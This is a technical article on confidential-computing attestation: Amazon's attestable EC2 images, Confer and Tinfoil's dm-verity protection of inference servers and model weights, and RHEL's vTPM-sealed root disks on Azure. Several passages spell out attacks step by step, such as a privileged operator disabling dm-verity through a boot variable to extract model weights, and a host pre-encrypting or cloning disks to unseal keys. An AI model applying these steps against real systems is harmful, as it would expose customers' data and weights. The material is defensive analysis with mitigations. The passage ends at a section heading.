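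Secure Boot is a firmware feature that starts only programs signed with permitted keys. An owner who signs each new UKI with the same certificate can keep one PCR 7 value in the key policy through every update. But old images with known flaws also carry a valid signature. To exclude them, the owner has to issue a new certificate, install it in new images and change the policy.

### How added text could switch off dm-verity

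On 5 December 2025 Amazon's developers disclosed a weakness in policies that relied on PCR 4 alone. OSV's *GHSA-xrv8-2pf5-f3q7* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which concerns nitro-tpm-pcr-compute, the program that calculates the reference values. The attack itself happens during boot.

UEFI firmware keeps settings in variables, and a boot variable can specify a program to start and text to pass to it. EC2 keeps these variables in a data store called UefiData, which sufficiently privileged operators of the account can modify. With Secure Boot disabled, the UKI accepted text from such a variable as kernel options.

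An operator who wanted the model weights from the demonstration could have proceeded like this, if the owner's policy checked only PCR 4:

1. The operator copies the attestable image and adds a program to its root filesystem that sends out the decrypted weights. The UKI stays as it is.
2. The operator sets a boot variable with text that turns off the integrity check on the root filesystem.
3. The firmware hashes the UKI and extends PCR 4, which takes its expected value.
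4. The boot stub accepts the added text and records it in PCR 12.
5. The genuine kernel and initramfs mount the altered root filesystem without dm-verity.
6. The instance sends KMS a validly signed document. KMS finds the right value in PCR 4 and releases the key.

The original root hash is still in the UKI, and PCR 4 still commits to it, but the added text stops the initramfs from using it.

According to the advisory, the boot software appends the outside text to the built-in command line. But according to the manual from systemd, the project that supplies the boot stub, such text overrides the built-in line. The attack is possible in both cases, because an operator who has to replace the line can copy the harmless options and leave out those for dm-verity.

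The advisory rates the flaw 6.0 out of 10, or medium. It lists the impact on confidentiality and integrity as high, but the score is lower because the attacker needs high privileges. The same formula would give 7.7 if the attacker needed no privileges. That reduction is misleading for a customer who chose an attestable image to keep out privileged account operators, since those operators are the expected attackers.

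### The missing comparison

The firmware measured the UKI with its root hash, the boot stub measured the added text, and the signed document contained both results. But the verifier did not compare the register for the added text with an expected value. In EVE OS, by contrast, no sealed register covered the whole root filesystem, so a stricter comparison would not have helped.

The omission was easy to make because owners copied their expected values from the tool's output. Amazon's developers released version 1.0.0 on 22 October 2025 and the repaired version, 1.1.0, on 1 December, according to Lib.rs' *nitro-tpm-pcr-compute* (2025). The repaired version also outputs PCR 12, always with the value zero.

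Zero is the right value because PCR 12 starts at zero, and once the boot stub has recorded even one item, nobody knows how to find further input that would return the register to 48 zero bytes. An all-zero PCR 12 shows that the boot stub recorded no outside command line. The tool can check this without a list of the text an attacker might use.

The new version does not change the boot process or any policy already in KMS. The owner has to add the PCR 12 condition to each existing policy, which also works without the new tool.

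The advisory's other remedy is to enable Secure Boot and check PCR 7. When Secure Boot is on and the UKI has a built-in command line, the boot stub ignores any command line supplied from outside. The policy must also check PCR 7 because the operator might use access to UefiData to turn Secure Boot off again, which would change the register's value. The expected value must come from an image with Secure Boot enabled.

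| What the policy checks | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 4 only, Secure Boot off | Adds text to the command line | KMS releases the key to an altered system |
| PCR 4 and a zero PCR 12, Secure Boot off | Adds text to the command line | KMS refuses |
| PCR 7 with Secure Boot on | Adds text to the command line | The boot stub ignores the text |
| PCR 7 with Secure Boot on | Turns Secure Boot off and adds text | KMS refuses |

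Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting nitro-tpm-pcr-compute package* (2025) credits Alexander Graf, one of the two engineers who gave the re:Invent talk, with reporting the vulnerability. In the talk, Graf described PCR 4 as a single number from which a customer could infer everything in the system. This is true only if no text from outside the UKI changes how it boots. Later in the session, his colleague said a verifier should check at least PCRs 4, 7 and 12.

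Amazon's documentation is also inconsistent. The example policy in the EC2 guide requires both the expected PCR 4 and a zero PCR 12, but the example on the *Condition keys for NitroTPM* page in the KMS guide checks only PCR 4. That page is meant to explain the syntax, but a customer who copied its example for an instance without Secure Boot would recreate the weakness.

Besides an outside command line, the boot stub accepts add-on files from the partition that holds the UKI. According to the systemd manual, the stub measures credentials, configuration extensions and add-ons with further kernel options into PCR 12, so requiring PCR 12 to be zero excludes them too. It measures system extensions, which can add programs to the initramfs, into PCR 13. The manual recommends protecting these extensions with signed dm-verity images. An owner whose initramfs would accept unsigned extensions should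 also require PCR 13 to be zero.

### Why instances must restart in their original state

AWS explains that NitroTPM recalculates its PCR values at every reboot, and KMS compares them with the same reference values each time. An instance that kept software changes across a restart would no longer match. AWS therefore tells customers to build images that always return to their original boot state. EROFS prevents ordinary writes to the root filesystem, and the sample image keeps changes to directories such as /etc and /var in memory, so they are lost at restart.

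With dm-verity, a lasting change to the disk causes one of two failures. If somebody alters a block but not the root hash, PCR 4 stays the same, but the kernel rejects the block. If they also rebuild the hash tree and put the new root hash into the UKI, the system can read its disk, but PCR 4 changes, so any policy that checks PCR 4 blocks release of the key.

This applies to legitimate changes too, so an administrator can't install a security update on a running instance and expect it to survive. The owner has to build a new image and, with standard boot, add its PCR 4 value to the key policy. The owner should then remove the old value, or KMS will continue to release keys to the vulnerable image.

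Attestation checks only what the instance booted. If an attacker later takes over a running program in memory, PCR 4 and PCR 12 keep their boot-time values, and the instance can still obtain keys. Restarting the instance removes the attacker's changes from memory but leaves the vulnerability in the image.

Persistent data has to be stored on a separate disk. One of Amazon's samples runs the PostgreSQL database on an attestable image and stores its data on a LUKS-encrypted volume, so the database can change while the measured operating system stays the same. The instance unlocks the volume with a key from KMS after attestation.

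## Confer and Tinfoil: covering an inference server and its model weights

Amazon's demonstration kept the language model's weights outside the measured image and recorded their hash in a separate register. Confer and Tinfoil, two AI services that run on confidential VMs, use dm-verity to tie an inference server to the launch measurement. Confer's design, published in January 2026, puts the serving software in one verified root filesystem. Tinfoil followed in February with Modelwrap, a tool that puts model weights on their own verified disk.

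An inference server is the program that loads a model's weights and computes answers with them. It handles every prompt in plain text, so an altered copy could pass prompts to the operator however well the processor isolates the VM's memory. Altered weights are harder to notice. Tinfoil's blog post on Modelwrap (2026) gives the example of a provider that quietly serves a quantized model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, or shortens the context window when traffic is heavy. Customers would notice, at most, worse answers.

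### Confer's single root filesystem

openinertia's *Confer Image*, a public fork of Confer's image repository, lists the main contents of the root filesystem: Ubuntu 24.04, NVIDIA's GPU drivers, the inference server vLLM and a Java runtime for Confer's proxy. The root hash is on the kernel command line, which is part of the boot measurements. One hash therefore covers the drivers, the server and the proxy together.

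Confer's clients compare the measurements with a signed manifest in a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Outsiders can see which versions Confer has listed there, and they can build the image themselves to find out what a version contains.

The README gives two commands for building the image. `nix develop` opens an environment in which the Nix package manager supplies the build tools, and `make build` runs mkosi, a program that assembles operating system images. The build writes four files: the kernel, the initramfs, the root filesystem and the kernel command line, which includes the root hash. If an outsider's build produces the same root hash as Confer's, the two root filesystems are identical. The outsider can then calculate the expected measurements from these files and the VM's firmware and settings.

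Building the same source twice does not normally produce the same bytes. Slides from FOSDEM (2024), a conference for open-source developers, list timestamps, randomness, undeclared inputs and the compiler toolchain as causes. For example, a filesystem records when each file last changed, so two builds a minute apart can have different root hashes even if their programs are identical. The slides recommend taking the build tools from Nix, fixing the version of every distribution package in a lockfile, and building in a sandbox.

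Other projects have chosen similar tools. Flashbots' *Building Trust Through Reproducibility* explains that the organization is moving its system images from Yocto, another build system, to mkosi, partly to use Debian's large stock of reproducible packages. Cocoon's *TDX and Guest Images* also describes using mkosi and Debian for VMs on Intel TDX.

### What a hash proves if nobody can rebuild it

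If Confer published the root hash but nobody else could reproduce it from the source code, a client could still verify that today's server has the same filesystem as yesterday's and that other customers get the same one. But the client couldn't detect a backdoor that had been in the filesystem from the first day, because the hash would still match.

According to Tinfoil's documentation, a transparency log records which binary a build produced but doesn't prove that the binary matches the published source. Tinfoil has GitHub's servers build each release and record the expected measurements in Sigstore, a public log. Clients use the logged values because rebuilding the image before every connection would take too long. Auditors can rebuild it from time to time to check those values.

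*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, September 2026) reports how often such a rebuild works. The study covers trusted execution environments, which include both confidential VMs and Intel SGX, an older technology that isolates a single process. The researchers started with 232 applications from a public list of SGX projects and 35 products from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. They removed inactive projects, products that customers could not buy directly, and software that did not run in a trusted execution environment, which left 115 deployments.

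A rebuild needs the source code and a reference to compare the result with, either a published measurement or a release binary. Of the 115 deployments, 88 lacked the source code, a reference or both. For the other 27, the researchers compiled the latest release, extracted its measurement and compared it with the reference. When this failed, they asked the developers for help.

They could compile 25 of the 27 without help, but the other two needed software that was no longer available. Seven measurements matched with public documentation alone, and three more matched after the developers supplied unpublished details. The remaining 105 deployments (91.3%) were not reproducible.

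That figure mostly reflects SGX, which accounts for 95 of the deployments. Among the confidential VMs, the researchers reproduced four of the 15 SEV-SNP deployments and none of the three TDX deployments. The difference between the technologies was not statistically significant.

The choice of build system mattered more. Excluding academic prototypes, the researchers reproduced three of the seven projects that used Nix, Bazel or Yocto, four of the 20 based on Docker, and three of the 57 with no identifiable main build system. The association is statistically significant, but seven projects are a small group, and teams that choose these tools may already care more about reproducibility. Confer's use of Nix is therefore a good sign, but somebody still has to run the build and compare the result.

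Many of the causes that the researchers could identify were mundane:

- **Build directory.** Microsoft's CCF framework for SGX matched only when they built it in the directory /_w/CCF, as Microsoft's own build system did.
- **Operating system.** The documentation of Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in SGX, named Ubuntu 22.04, but matching the release required Debian 11 with particular packages and compiler settings.
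- **Generated secrets.** SGX versions of the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB create a new certificate during each build, so their measurements can never match.

A certificate created during the build would change a dm-verity root hash in the same way. SNPGuard avoids one such case by generating its SSH host keys at boot. For 11 of the 17 deployments that had a reference but did not match it, the developers never replied, and the cause remains unknown because the measurement doesn't show what differed.

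Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX projects. Ten said they neither prioritized nor considered reproducibility. One who thought it essential said, "It's not a feature. It's an assumption." The researchers add that not every user has to rebuild the software, because a few skilled people could do so and publish the resulting measurements.

### Confer's weights

The README of Confer's image doesn't mention model weights, and none of its four output files is a separate weights disk. If the weights are in the root filesystem, the root hash covers them like any other file. If the VM loads them from elsewhere after boot, the root hash can cover them only indirectly, through a program in the filesystem that checks them against a hash that is also part of the measured state. The README doesn't describe such a program.

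A client that matches Confer's manifest can therefore identify the serving software, but the image's documentation doesn't establish which model that software runs. Tinfoil designed Modelwrap to identify the model.

### How Modelwrap packages a model

Modelwrap takes a model from Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish open weights, and turns it into a read-only disk image:

1. **Choose a revision.** The user names a repository and one specific commit, which identifies a fixed version of its files. Modelwrap downloads them, compares them with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a standard directory structure.
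2. **Build the filesystem.** Modelwrap writes the files into an EROFS image, the same read-only format that Amazon uses.
3. **Compute the hash tree.** The standard tool veritysetup builds a dm-verity tree over the image and outputs the root hash.
4. **Commit to the root hash.** The operator puts it into the configuration of the confidential VM before launch.
5. **Check each read.** The VM mounts the image through dm-verity. When vLLM loads the weights, the kernel checks each block that comes from the disk.

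vLLM reads the weights as ordinary files and needs no changes. Tinfoil can therefore use the standard version, which saves auditors from examining a modified one.

Steps 1 to 3 must produce the same bytes on every machine so that outsiders can check the root hash of a public model. According to Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), which documents a July version of the tool, Modelwrap runs inside a container image with fixed versions of the filesystem and hashing programs. It derives the salt from the model's name and revision because a random salt would give every build a different root hash.

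A later version of the EROFS tools might arrange the same files differently. Tinfoil's *Model weights* describes numbered "pack schemas", each of which fixes a file layout and a set of tools. To check a model, anyone can repeat the build with the stated commit and schema and compare the root hash with the one in the VM's configuration. A match shows that the VM uses the files from that Hugging Face commit.

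The documentation uses Google's Gemma 4 31B as an example. The model's configuration entry consists of the root hash, the size of the data in bytes (62,578,683,904, or 15,277,999 blocks) and an identifier. The VM also uses the size to find where the hash tree begins. It derives the salt from the model's name and revision, and the block size and hash algorithm are constants in the program. Modelwrap still writes the usual dm-verity header to the disk, but the VM ignores it, so the host gains nothing by editing it.

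### Which measured value carries the root hash

Tinfoil's own descriptions differ on how the root hash gets into the attestation report. The blog post has it travel on the kernel command line. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a longer route through a configuration file called tinfoil-config.yml:

1. The configuration file contains the root hash of the weights.
2. The kernel command line contains the SHA-256 hash of the configuration file.
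3. The launch measurement on SEV-SNP, or RTMR[2] on TDX, covers the command line.
4. During boot, a program in the VM compares the configuration file on the disk with the hash on the command line. The VM then opens the weights through dm-verity with the root hash from the file.

By this account, the command line contains a hash of the file that holds the root hash, not the root hash itself. The blog post leaves out this step. The protection is equally strong as long as the boot program checks the file against that hash and then uses the copy it checked, since the host could change the file on the disk afterwards. Tinfoil's format for both platforms lists the values for clients to compare: the launch measurement for SEV-SNP, and RTMR[1] and RTMR[2] for TDX.

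The configuration file also covers settings that a root hash of the weights cannot. According to Tinfoil's *Configuration reference*, the file fixes the number of processors and GPUs, the hash of each container image and the inference server's startup arguments. If the operator used one of these arguments to shorten the context window, the configuration file and the measurement would change, even though the weights and their root hash would stay the same.

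The file can name an environment variable or a secret without giving its value, which the VM receives at deployment. An auditor therefore has to check whether any of these variables could change how the model runs.

Most customers of Tinfoil's public service rely on a router to check the weights' measurement. Their software verifies the router, which runs in its own confidential VM, and the router verifies the VM that runs the model. The router's measured code contains a fixed list that maps each model name to a public repository with a configuration file, so Tinfoil cannot assign a model to a different repository without changing the router's measurement.

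However, the router accepts the latest release of the assigned repository, so Tinfoil could publish a release with different weights under the same model name without any change to the router's code. The change would be visible in the public repository and in Sigstore, and the router publishes the release and measurement it currently accepts for each model. A customer who needs a particular set of weights has to check these records, because a successful connection to the router doesn't guarantee that the weights haven't changed.

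### Why Tinfoil rejected two simpler designs

Tinfoil stores model weights on disks separate from the VM image because most of the image is the same for every model. This lets Tinfoil maintain one image and combine it with many models, and an outsider can check a model's weights without rebuilding the operating system. If the weights were in the image, a single root hash would cover them together with the software.

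Signing the model files would be simpler still. Sigstore has a tool for this, and a server could verify the signature after downloading the files. But as with EVE OS's hash of a whole disk image, a hostile host could change the files after the check and before vLLM loads them.

The server could also copy the weights into its encrypted memory first and verify the signature there. That would need enough memory for the entire model, and Tinfoil's largest memory setting, 512 GB, is too small for the 554 GB model it tested.

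Signatures and dm-verity can also work together. The Linux kernel documentation describes an option that makes the kernel check a signature on the root hash when it opens the disk. The signature would identify the publisher of the weights, and dm-verity would still check every read.

### Storage, build time and loading speed

The hash tree adds the usual 0.8% or so to the size of the image, which is about 493 MB for the Gemma model above. Tinfoil measured how long it took to package three models:

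| Model | Size | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 min 5 s |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 min 25 s |

Most of this time goes into writing the EROFS image and computing the hashes. The rate for the two large models is roughly 0.7 GB per second. Tinfoil does this only once for each version of a model, whereas the server has to read the weights every time it starts.

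Tinfoil measured how much dm-verity slows "cold" reads, in which none of the data is in memory yet and the kernel has to fetch and check every block. On a fast NVMe drive, these reads took about 80% longer with dm-verity.

A comparison from October 2026 found a larger slowdown. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-STORE*, present a new storage system for confidential VMs, but they first measured the protection that Linux already offers. The table shows their read speeds, with the time that a 554 GB model would take to load at each speed in a confidential VM:

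| Protection | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM | Time for 554 GB in a confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41 GB/s | 6.56 GB/s | 1 min 24 s |
| LUKS with AES-XTS | 10.33 GB/s | 4.10 GB/s | 2 min 15 s |
| LUKS with AES-XTS and SHA-256 check values | 5.94 GB/s | 4.11 GB/s | 2 min 15 s |
| LUKS with AEGIS-128, a cipher with built-in check values | 8.14 GB/s | 5.07 GB/s | 1 min 49 s |
| dm-verity | 3.42 GB/s | 2.53 GB/s | 3 min 39 s |

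With dm-verity, loading takes about 2.6 times as long as with no protection, compared with 1.8 times in Tinfoil's test. The two teams used different machines, and the slowdown also depends on the disk. Hashing limits the loading speed on a very fast drive, but loading the model from a network volume that delivers 1 GB per second would take more than nine minutes even without dm-verity, which might add little to that time.

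The extra time, about two and a quarter minutes, hardly matters for a server that then runs for weeks, but it matters more for a service that starts a model only when a customer asks for it.

Even without disk protection, the confidential VM reads at about half the speed of the ordinary one. Sommer and colleagues attribute confidential VMs' lower speed mainly to extra copying through buffers shared with the host.

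These results contradict SNPGuard's prediction that a disk with dm-verity would probably be faster than an encrypted one with check values. The speed of the algorithms explains part of the difference. In a confidential VM, the kernel's AES-XTS code processed 5.98 GB per second in blocks of 4 KB, while its SHA-256 code processed 0.98 GB. But this can't explain all of the difference, because LUKS with SHA-256 check values was also faster than dm-verity. LUKS used more of the processor's capacity (68% against 50%), so it may have spread the work over more cores.

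Linux 6.19 speeds up dm-verity's hashing. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous step, so a processor core hashing one block spends part of its time waiting. *Optimize dm-verity using 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing* (Biggers, 2025) changed dm-verity to hash two data blocks together, alternating between them on the same core. This made the hashing itself up to 98% faster on x86 processors and up to 70% faster on Arm.

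The gain for a complete disk read is smaller because the kernel also has to fetch and copy the data. Biggers saw about 35% more throughput for cold reads, but noted that large variation made this hard to measure. He left hash-tree blocks out of the change because there are far fewer of them than data blocks.

If Tinfoil's servers got the full 35% gain, loading with dm-verity would take about a third longer than without it, instead of 80% longer. The same gain over the 2.53 GB per second in the table would shorten the loading time for 554 GB from 3 min 39 s to about 2 min 42 s, assuming that Sommer and colleagues measured a kernel without the change.

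### Secret weights

A company with a private model also has to encrypt the weights, and Modelwrap can do this with dm-crypt. It builds the EROFS image and its hash tree as usual, then encrypts both with AES-XTS. At boot, the VM decrypts the disk and dm-verity checks the decrypted blocks.

This order makes up for the lack of check values in AES-XTS, because dm-verity rejects any block that the host has altered or replaced with an older version. Tinfoil's optional writable volumes don't have this protection, and Tinfoil warns in its documentation that a host can replay old sectors or restore an old copy of the whole disk.

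The owner keeps a 64-byte master key, from which Modelwrap derives a separate key for each packaged model. The calculation includes the root hash, so a new version of the weights gets a new disk key. The VM must receive the key only after attestation, through an exchange like the one in SNPGuard. Neither Tinfoil nor Sommer and colleagues published performance measurements of dm-crypt and dm-verity together, but the combination is unlikely to be faster than dm-verity alone.

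Other companies describe similar arrangements without requiring dm-verity for the weights. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the encrypted weights can be inside the VM image, on encrypted storage or on a server from which the VM fetches them after boot. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a key-release authority sends the model key only to a VM whose attestation evidence matches the model provider's policy.

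In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the model provider verifies the environment before releasing the key to the weights, and the user separately verifies that the environment runs the approved model and inference software. Encryption and controlled key release keep the provider's weights secret, but the user can't tell from them which weights the key unlocked. To check this, the user needs a hash of the weights in the measured state, as in Modelwrap's configuration file or in PCR 15 in Amazon's demonstration.

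If a model is secret, users can't reproduce its root hash by repeating the build from the original files. They can still verify that the weights are the same today as yesterday, and the same for every customer who sees that root hash. If an independent laboratory tests the model's safety and publishes the root hash of the version it tested, users can verify that they are getting that version. They can't verify the provider's claims about how it trained the model or what data it used.

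The published root hash reveals a little about secret weights. Because Modelwrap's output is reproducible, anyone who obtains a copy of the files can package them under the same name and revision and compare the hashes. A match would confirm that a leaked copy is genuine, or that a supposedly private model is identical to a public one. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash.

Users of a private model may also have to trust the software around it. In NVIDIA's arrangement, the model provider supplies the contents of the VM image, and NVIDIA lists a malicious image among the threats that confidential computing does not stop. The parties can agree on measured builds and permitted network connections without showing each other their source code. If the software handles customers' data, NVIDIA suggests the parties may still want a source review, an outside audit or evidence of a reproducible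 build.

### After the weights leave the disk

dm-verity checks data only on the way from the disk into the VM's memory. Once vLLM has copied the weights to the GPU, the kernel takes no further part in reading them. Inference therefore runs at full speed, but dm-verity won't detect a change to the weights in CPU or GPU memory.

Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that the processor's memory encryption doesn't extend to the GPU, though prompts, weights and intermediate results also pass through the GPU's memory. The GPU therefore needs its own confidential mode. Tinfoil's boot program requests an attestation from each NVIDIA GPU and stops the boot if the check fails, so a client that verifies the VM's measurement knows that the VM contains this program.

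On servers with several NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs, Tinfoil's configuration requires the customer to explicitly accept that NVLink, the direct link between the GPUs, is unencrypted. Someone with physical access to the link might be able to read data passing between GPUs, even though the disk and the memory at both ends are protected.

Software inside the VM can change the weights as well. An inference server may convert them to a less precise format while loading them, after dm-verity has verified every block. If the conversion is set by an argument in Tinfoil's configuration file, a customer can find it there. But attestation would not reveal that an attacker had altered the weights in memory through a flaw in the inference server, just as it does not reveal that a program was taken over after boot on Amazon's instances.

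## Red Hat Enterprise Linux: a root disk sealed to a virtual TPM

Amazon's attestable images and the servers of Confer and Tinfoil run from system disks that never change. Many cloud customers instead want an ordinary Linux server, where installed packages and edits to files in /etc survive a restart. dm-verity can't protect a disk that changes, so the VM has to encrypt it and obtain the key at every boot. Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), a commercial Linux distribution, gets the key from a vTPM when it runs as a confidential VM on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

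### How the VM unlocks its root

Red Hat described the boot process in 2023, when it released a preview image of RHEL 9.2 for Azure's SEV-SNP machines. The disk has a small unencrypted partition for the boot programs and a root partition in LUKS2 format:

1. The firmware, with Secure Boot on, starts shim, a small boot loader that Microsoft signs.
2. Shim checks Red Hat's signature on a UKI and starts it.
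3. The initramfs inside the UKI finds the root partition by its type. The usual method names the partition's identifier on the kernel command line, but a signed UKI has the same command line for every customer.
4. The initramfs reads a sealed copy of the disk key from the LUKS2 header and passes it to the vTPM.
5. The vTPM compares PCR 4 and PCR 7 with the values in the key's policy. If they match, it returns the key, and the initramfs unlocks the root.

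Nobody has to enter a password, and no server outside the cloud takes part, so the VM can restart unattended.

The policy needs PCR 4 because Red Hat also signs its traditional kernel, which loads a separate initramfs that Secure Boot does not check. A host could boot this kernel with an initramfs that steals the key. PCR 7 would stay the same because Red Hat signs both kernels, but PCR 4 would change.

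The PCR 4 value also changes with every update to the kernel or shim. Before the next restart, an update tool has to reseal the disk key to the new value and add the result to the LUKS2 header. Otherwise, the VM could not unlock its disk.

Azure encrypts the image before it reaches the machine that will run it, so the host can't plant a backdoor in it first. Azure doesn't need the vTPM's secrets to do this. The vTPM keeps the private half of a key pair called the storage root key (SRK), and anyone with the public half can seal a disk key to that vTPM. The 2023 preview used an experimental tool for this sealing. Red Hat's *Support remote sealing in systemd-cryptenroll/systemd-cryptsetup* records that systemd's standard disk encryption tools later gained the same ability.

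Customers who don't want Azure to encrypt the disk can encrypt it themselves. Red Hat (2025) published a procedure in which the customer creates a confidential VM, exports its public SRK and encrypts a RHEL image on their own machine. The customer then uploads the image and joins it to the VMGS, a small volume in which Azure keeps the vTPM's state. Red Hat had not decided to support the procedure in production, and it advised against using one SRK and VMGS for several disks.

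The instructions include no step to check that the exported key belongs to a genuine vTPM. If the host substituted its own public key, the customer would seal the disk key to the host. The customer therefore still has to trust the vTPM, although the procedure removes the need to trust Azure's encryption service.

### Where the vTPM keeps its state

A vTPM can unseal a key from an earlier boot only if it still has the same private keys, and it has to store them somewhere while the VM is off. Kuznetsov (2024), in *Linux on a Confidential VM in a cloud*, compared what the large clouds offered:

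| vTPM | Examples in 2024 | Can it unseal the disk key after a restart? | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps state, isolated from the host | Azure with SEV-SNP or TDX | Yes | Microsoft, for the isolation and for storing the state |
| Keeps state, no stated confidentiality from the host | AWS and Google Cloud with SEV-SNP | Yes | The host itself |
| Keeps no state | An option on Azure with TDX | No | The measured vTPM code, and an outside server that supplies the key |

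Kuznetsov, an engineer at Red Hat, notes that software inside the VM cannot prove Azure's isolation claim. A customer who treats the cloud provider as the adversary therefore has to trust Microsoft about the vTPMs in the first row, and gains little from those in the middle row.

A stateless vTPM, like the one Narayanan and colleagues built, requires less trust because it can be part of the VM's measured firmware, where a verifier can identify its code. But the VM then needs an attestation server to get its disk key, much as SNPGuard needs the owner. According to KVM Forum's *Coconut-SVSM* (2024), one open-source design also loses its stored data and counters at shutdown.

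### A disk that the host encrypted in advance

In May 2026 Red Hat published Kuznetsov's threat analysis of disks that the VM unlocks through a vTPM. He assumes that the host cannot read the VM's memory or the vTPM's private keys, but that it can read and write the disk at any time, even before the VM first runs. The host can also attach a different system disk and boot the VM from it, which lets the host use the vTPM as the VM's own operating system would.

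With this much access, the host can prepare a disk whose key it already has:

1. The host boots a system of its own with the customer's vTPM and reads the public SRK, which is not secret.
2. It takes the public RHEL image, encrypts it and keeps a copy of the disk key.
3. It seals the key to the vTPM, under the PCR values that a genuine boot produces.
4. It starts the customer's VM from this disk. The genuine shim and UKI run, the PCRs match, and the vTPM releases the key.
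5. The customer begins to store data, which the host can decrypt whenever it likes.

Every check succeeds because sealing restricts who can recover a key but doesn't restrict who can choose one. The host can also put a backdoor into the image before encrypting it. The backdoor would remain even if the VM later re-encrypted its disk with a new random key.

SNPGuard's encrypted workflow has a similar gap, but the disk's owner can recognize the right disk by the SSH host keys on it. A customer who starts from a public image can't do this because they haven't put anything secret on the disk yet.

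Letting the VM encrypt its own disk at first boot does not solve the problem. The VM creates an encrypted volume if it finds an empty disk, and opens the existing volume on later boots. If the host supplies a volume it made earlier, the VM treats its first boot as a later one. The host could also wait until the VM has created a volume, then replace it before the VM mounts it.

Systemd now defends against the exchange with the option `fixate-volume-key=`, which ties a disk's configuration entry to a hash derived from the disk's encryption key, according to systemd's *CHANGES WITH 260* (2026). The program systemd-repart, which creates the volume, can generate the hash. If the entry stays in the VM's protected memory until the volume is mounted, a volume with a different key will fail the hash comparison.

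A volume that existed before the first boot needs other evidence. Red Hat's analysis proposes a signed statement about where the disk was encrypted. If a separate system encrypts the disk, that system would sign a value derived from the disk key, together with facts about the source image and itself. If the VM encrypts its own disk, the statement would have to show that a confidential VM generated the key at a stage when nobody, including the VM's owner, could enter commands. Anyone who could log in at that stage might create a volume with a known key and obtain the same statement for it.

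The statement could be stored in the LUKS2 header or on the boot partition, because the host cannot forge the signature. The value derived from the key prevents the host from reusing a valid statement from a legitimate volume on a volume of its own.

This remains a proposal. *Full disk encryption for confidential computing guests in the cloud* (Sinha, 2026) still listed it as one in June, and the August draft of systemd's *CHANGES WITH 262* (2026) does not mention such a feature.

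### Another copy of the same image

The host can also try to extract the key of a disk it did not prepare. The sealed key is in the LUKS2 header, where anyone with access to the disk can copy it. According to Red Hat's analysis, breaking the encryption is impractical because the SRK on Azure is a 2048-bit RSA key. Producing the PCR values for which the vTPM will unseal the key is much easier.

Suppose the customer's VM runs an image from Azure's public marketplace. The host makes a second system disk from the same image, adds its own login and boots it with the customer's vTPM. Shim, the UKI and the Secure Boot settings are identical, so PCR 4 and PCR 7 have the right values. The host logs in as administrator and asks the vTPM to unseal the key that the host copied from the customer's disk.

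Identical PCR values do no harm on Amazon's attestable images, because all instances of one image run the same closed system. On a general-purpose image, the same measured programs will serve whoever has the password. The choice of PCRs determines how much of this difference a sealing policy can detect:

| PCRs in the policy | What they record | What they fail to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 4 | Hashes of shim and the UKI | VMs from the same image; the initramfs stage from a later login |
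| PCR 7 | Secure Boot settings and signing certificates | The same, and also different programs signed with the same keys |
| PCR 4 and 7 | Both of the above | VMs from the same image; the initramfs stage from a later login |
| PCR 11, alone or with PCR 4 and 7 | Contents of the UKI, and markers for the stages of booting | VMs from the same image at the same stage |
| PCR 12, 13 and 14, as additions | Extra kernel options and configuration, system extensions, and signing keys enrolled in shim | VMs with the same additions |
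| PCR 15, for data disks | A value derived from the root disk's key, the machine ID and filesystem labels | Root disks built with the same key and labels |

#### Barriers between boot stages

PCR 11 helps because systemd extends it with a fixed string at each stage of boot. It adds "enter-initrd" when the initramfs starts, "leave-initrd" just before the switch to the real root, and "sysinit" and "ready" before users can log in. An owner can seal the disk key to the value of PCR 11 after "enter-initrd". By the time anyone logs in, the later strings have changed the register, so the host in the example above could log in but not unseal the key.

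The sources don't document a finished equivalent barrier for PCR 7. Red Hat's analysis in May described one as a proposed feature. *systemd-261.1* (Dubbs) reproduces release notes for a service that extends PCRs 0 to 7, 9 and 12 to 14 with the string "os-separator" early in the boot. Its stated purpose is to separate the firmware's measurements from the operating system's. It may not stop the attack, because that boundary is different from the one between the initramfs and the running system.

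The new string also affects policies unrelated to this attack. Amazon's remedy for added kernel options requires PCR 12 to be zero. An image that runs this service would no longer meet that condition, so the image's owner would have to calculate a new expected value.

#### Keeping the host out of the initramfs

With a stage barrier in place, the host needs to run its own commands inside the initramfs. Red Hat's analysis lists three conditions for preventing this.

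The VM must boot from a UKI. If the kernel and initramfs are separate, PCRs 4, 7 and 11 don't cover the initramfs, so the host can replace it with its own and unseal the key from that. The UKI is also needed for the markers in PCR 11, because systemd adds them only when the UKI's boot stub is used. RHEL's images for confidential VMs on Azure have had a UKI since the 2023 preview.

The initramfs must not offer an emergency console. Otherwise the host could make the boot fail, for instance by damaging the root disk, and type commands there while PCR 11 still has its initramfs value. The distributor has to remove the console when it builds the UKI, because customers cannot change a signed initramfs.

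The policy must also account for the extensions that the boot stub accepts. By default these need a valid signature, but shim accepts keys enrolled by the machine's owner (Machine Owner Keys) as well as the distributor's. A host could enrol a key, use it to sign an extension that unseals the disk key, and put that extension on the boot partition. PCR 4 and PCR 7 would not change, because extensions aren't UEFI programs. Adding PCRs 12, 13 and 14 to the policy would reveal both the extension and the new key.

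Red Hat's analysis assigns system extensions to PCR 12 and configuration extensions to PCR 13, while systemd's *TPM2 PCR MEASUREMENTS* lists the reverse. The mix-up is harmless if the policy includes both registers, but it could mislead an owner who wants to include only one.

#### Binding data disks to the root

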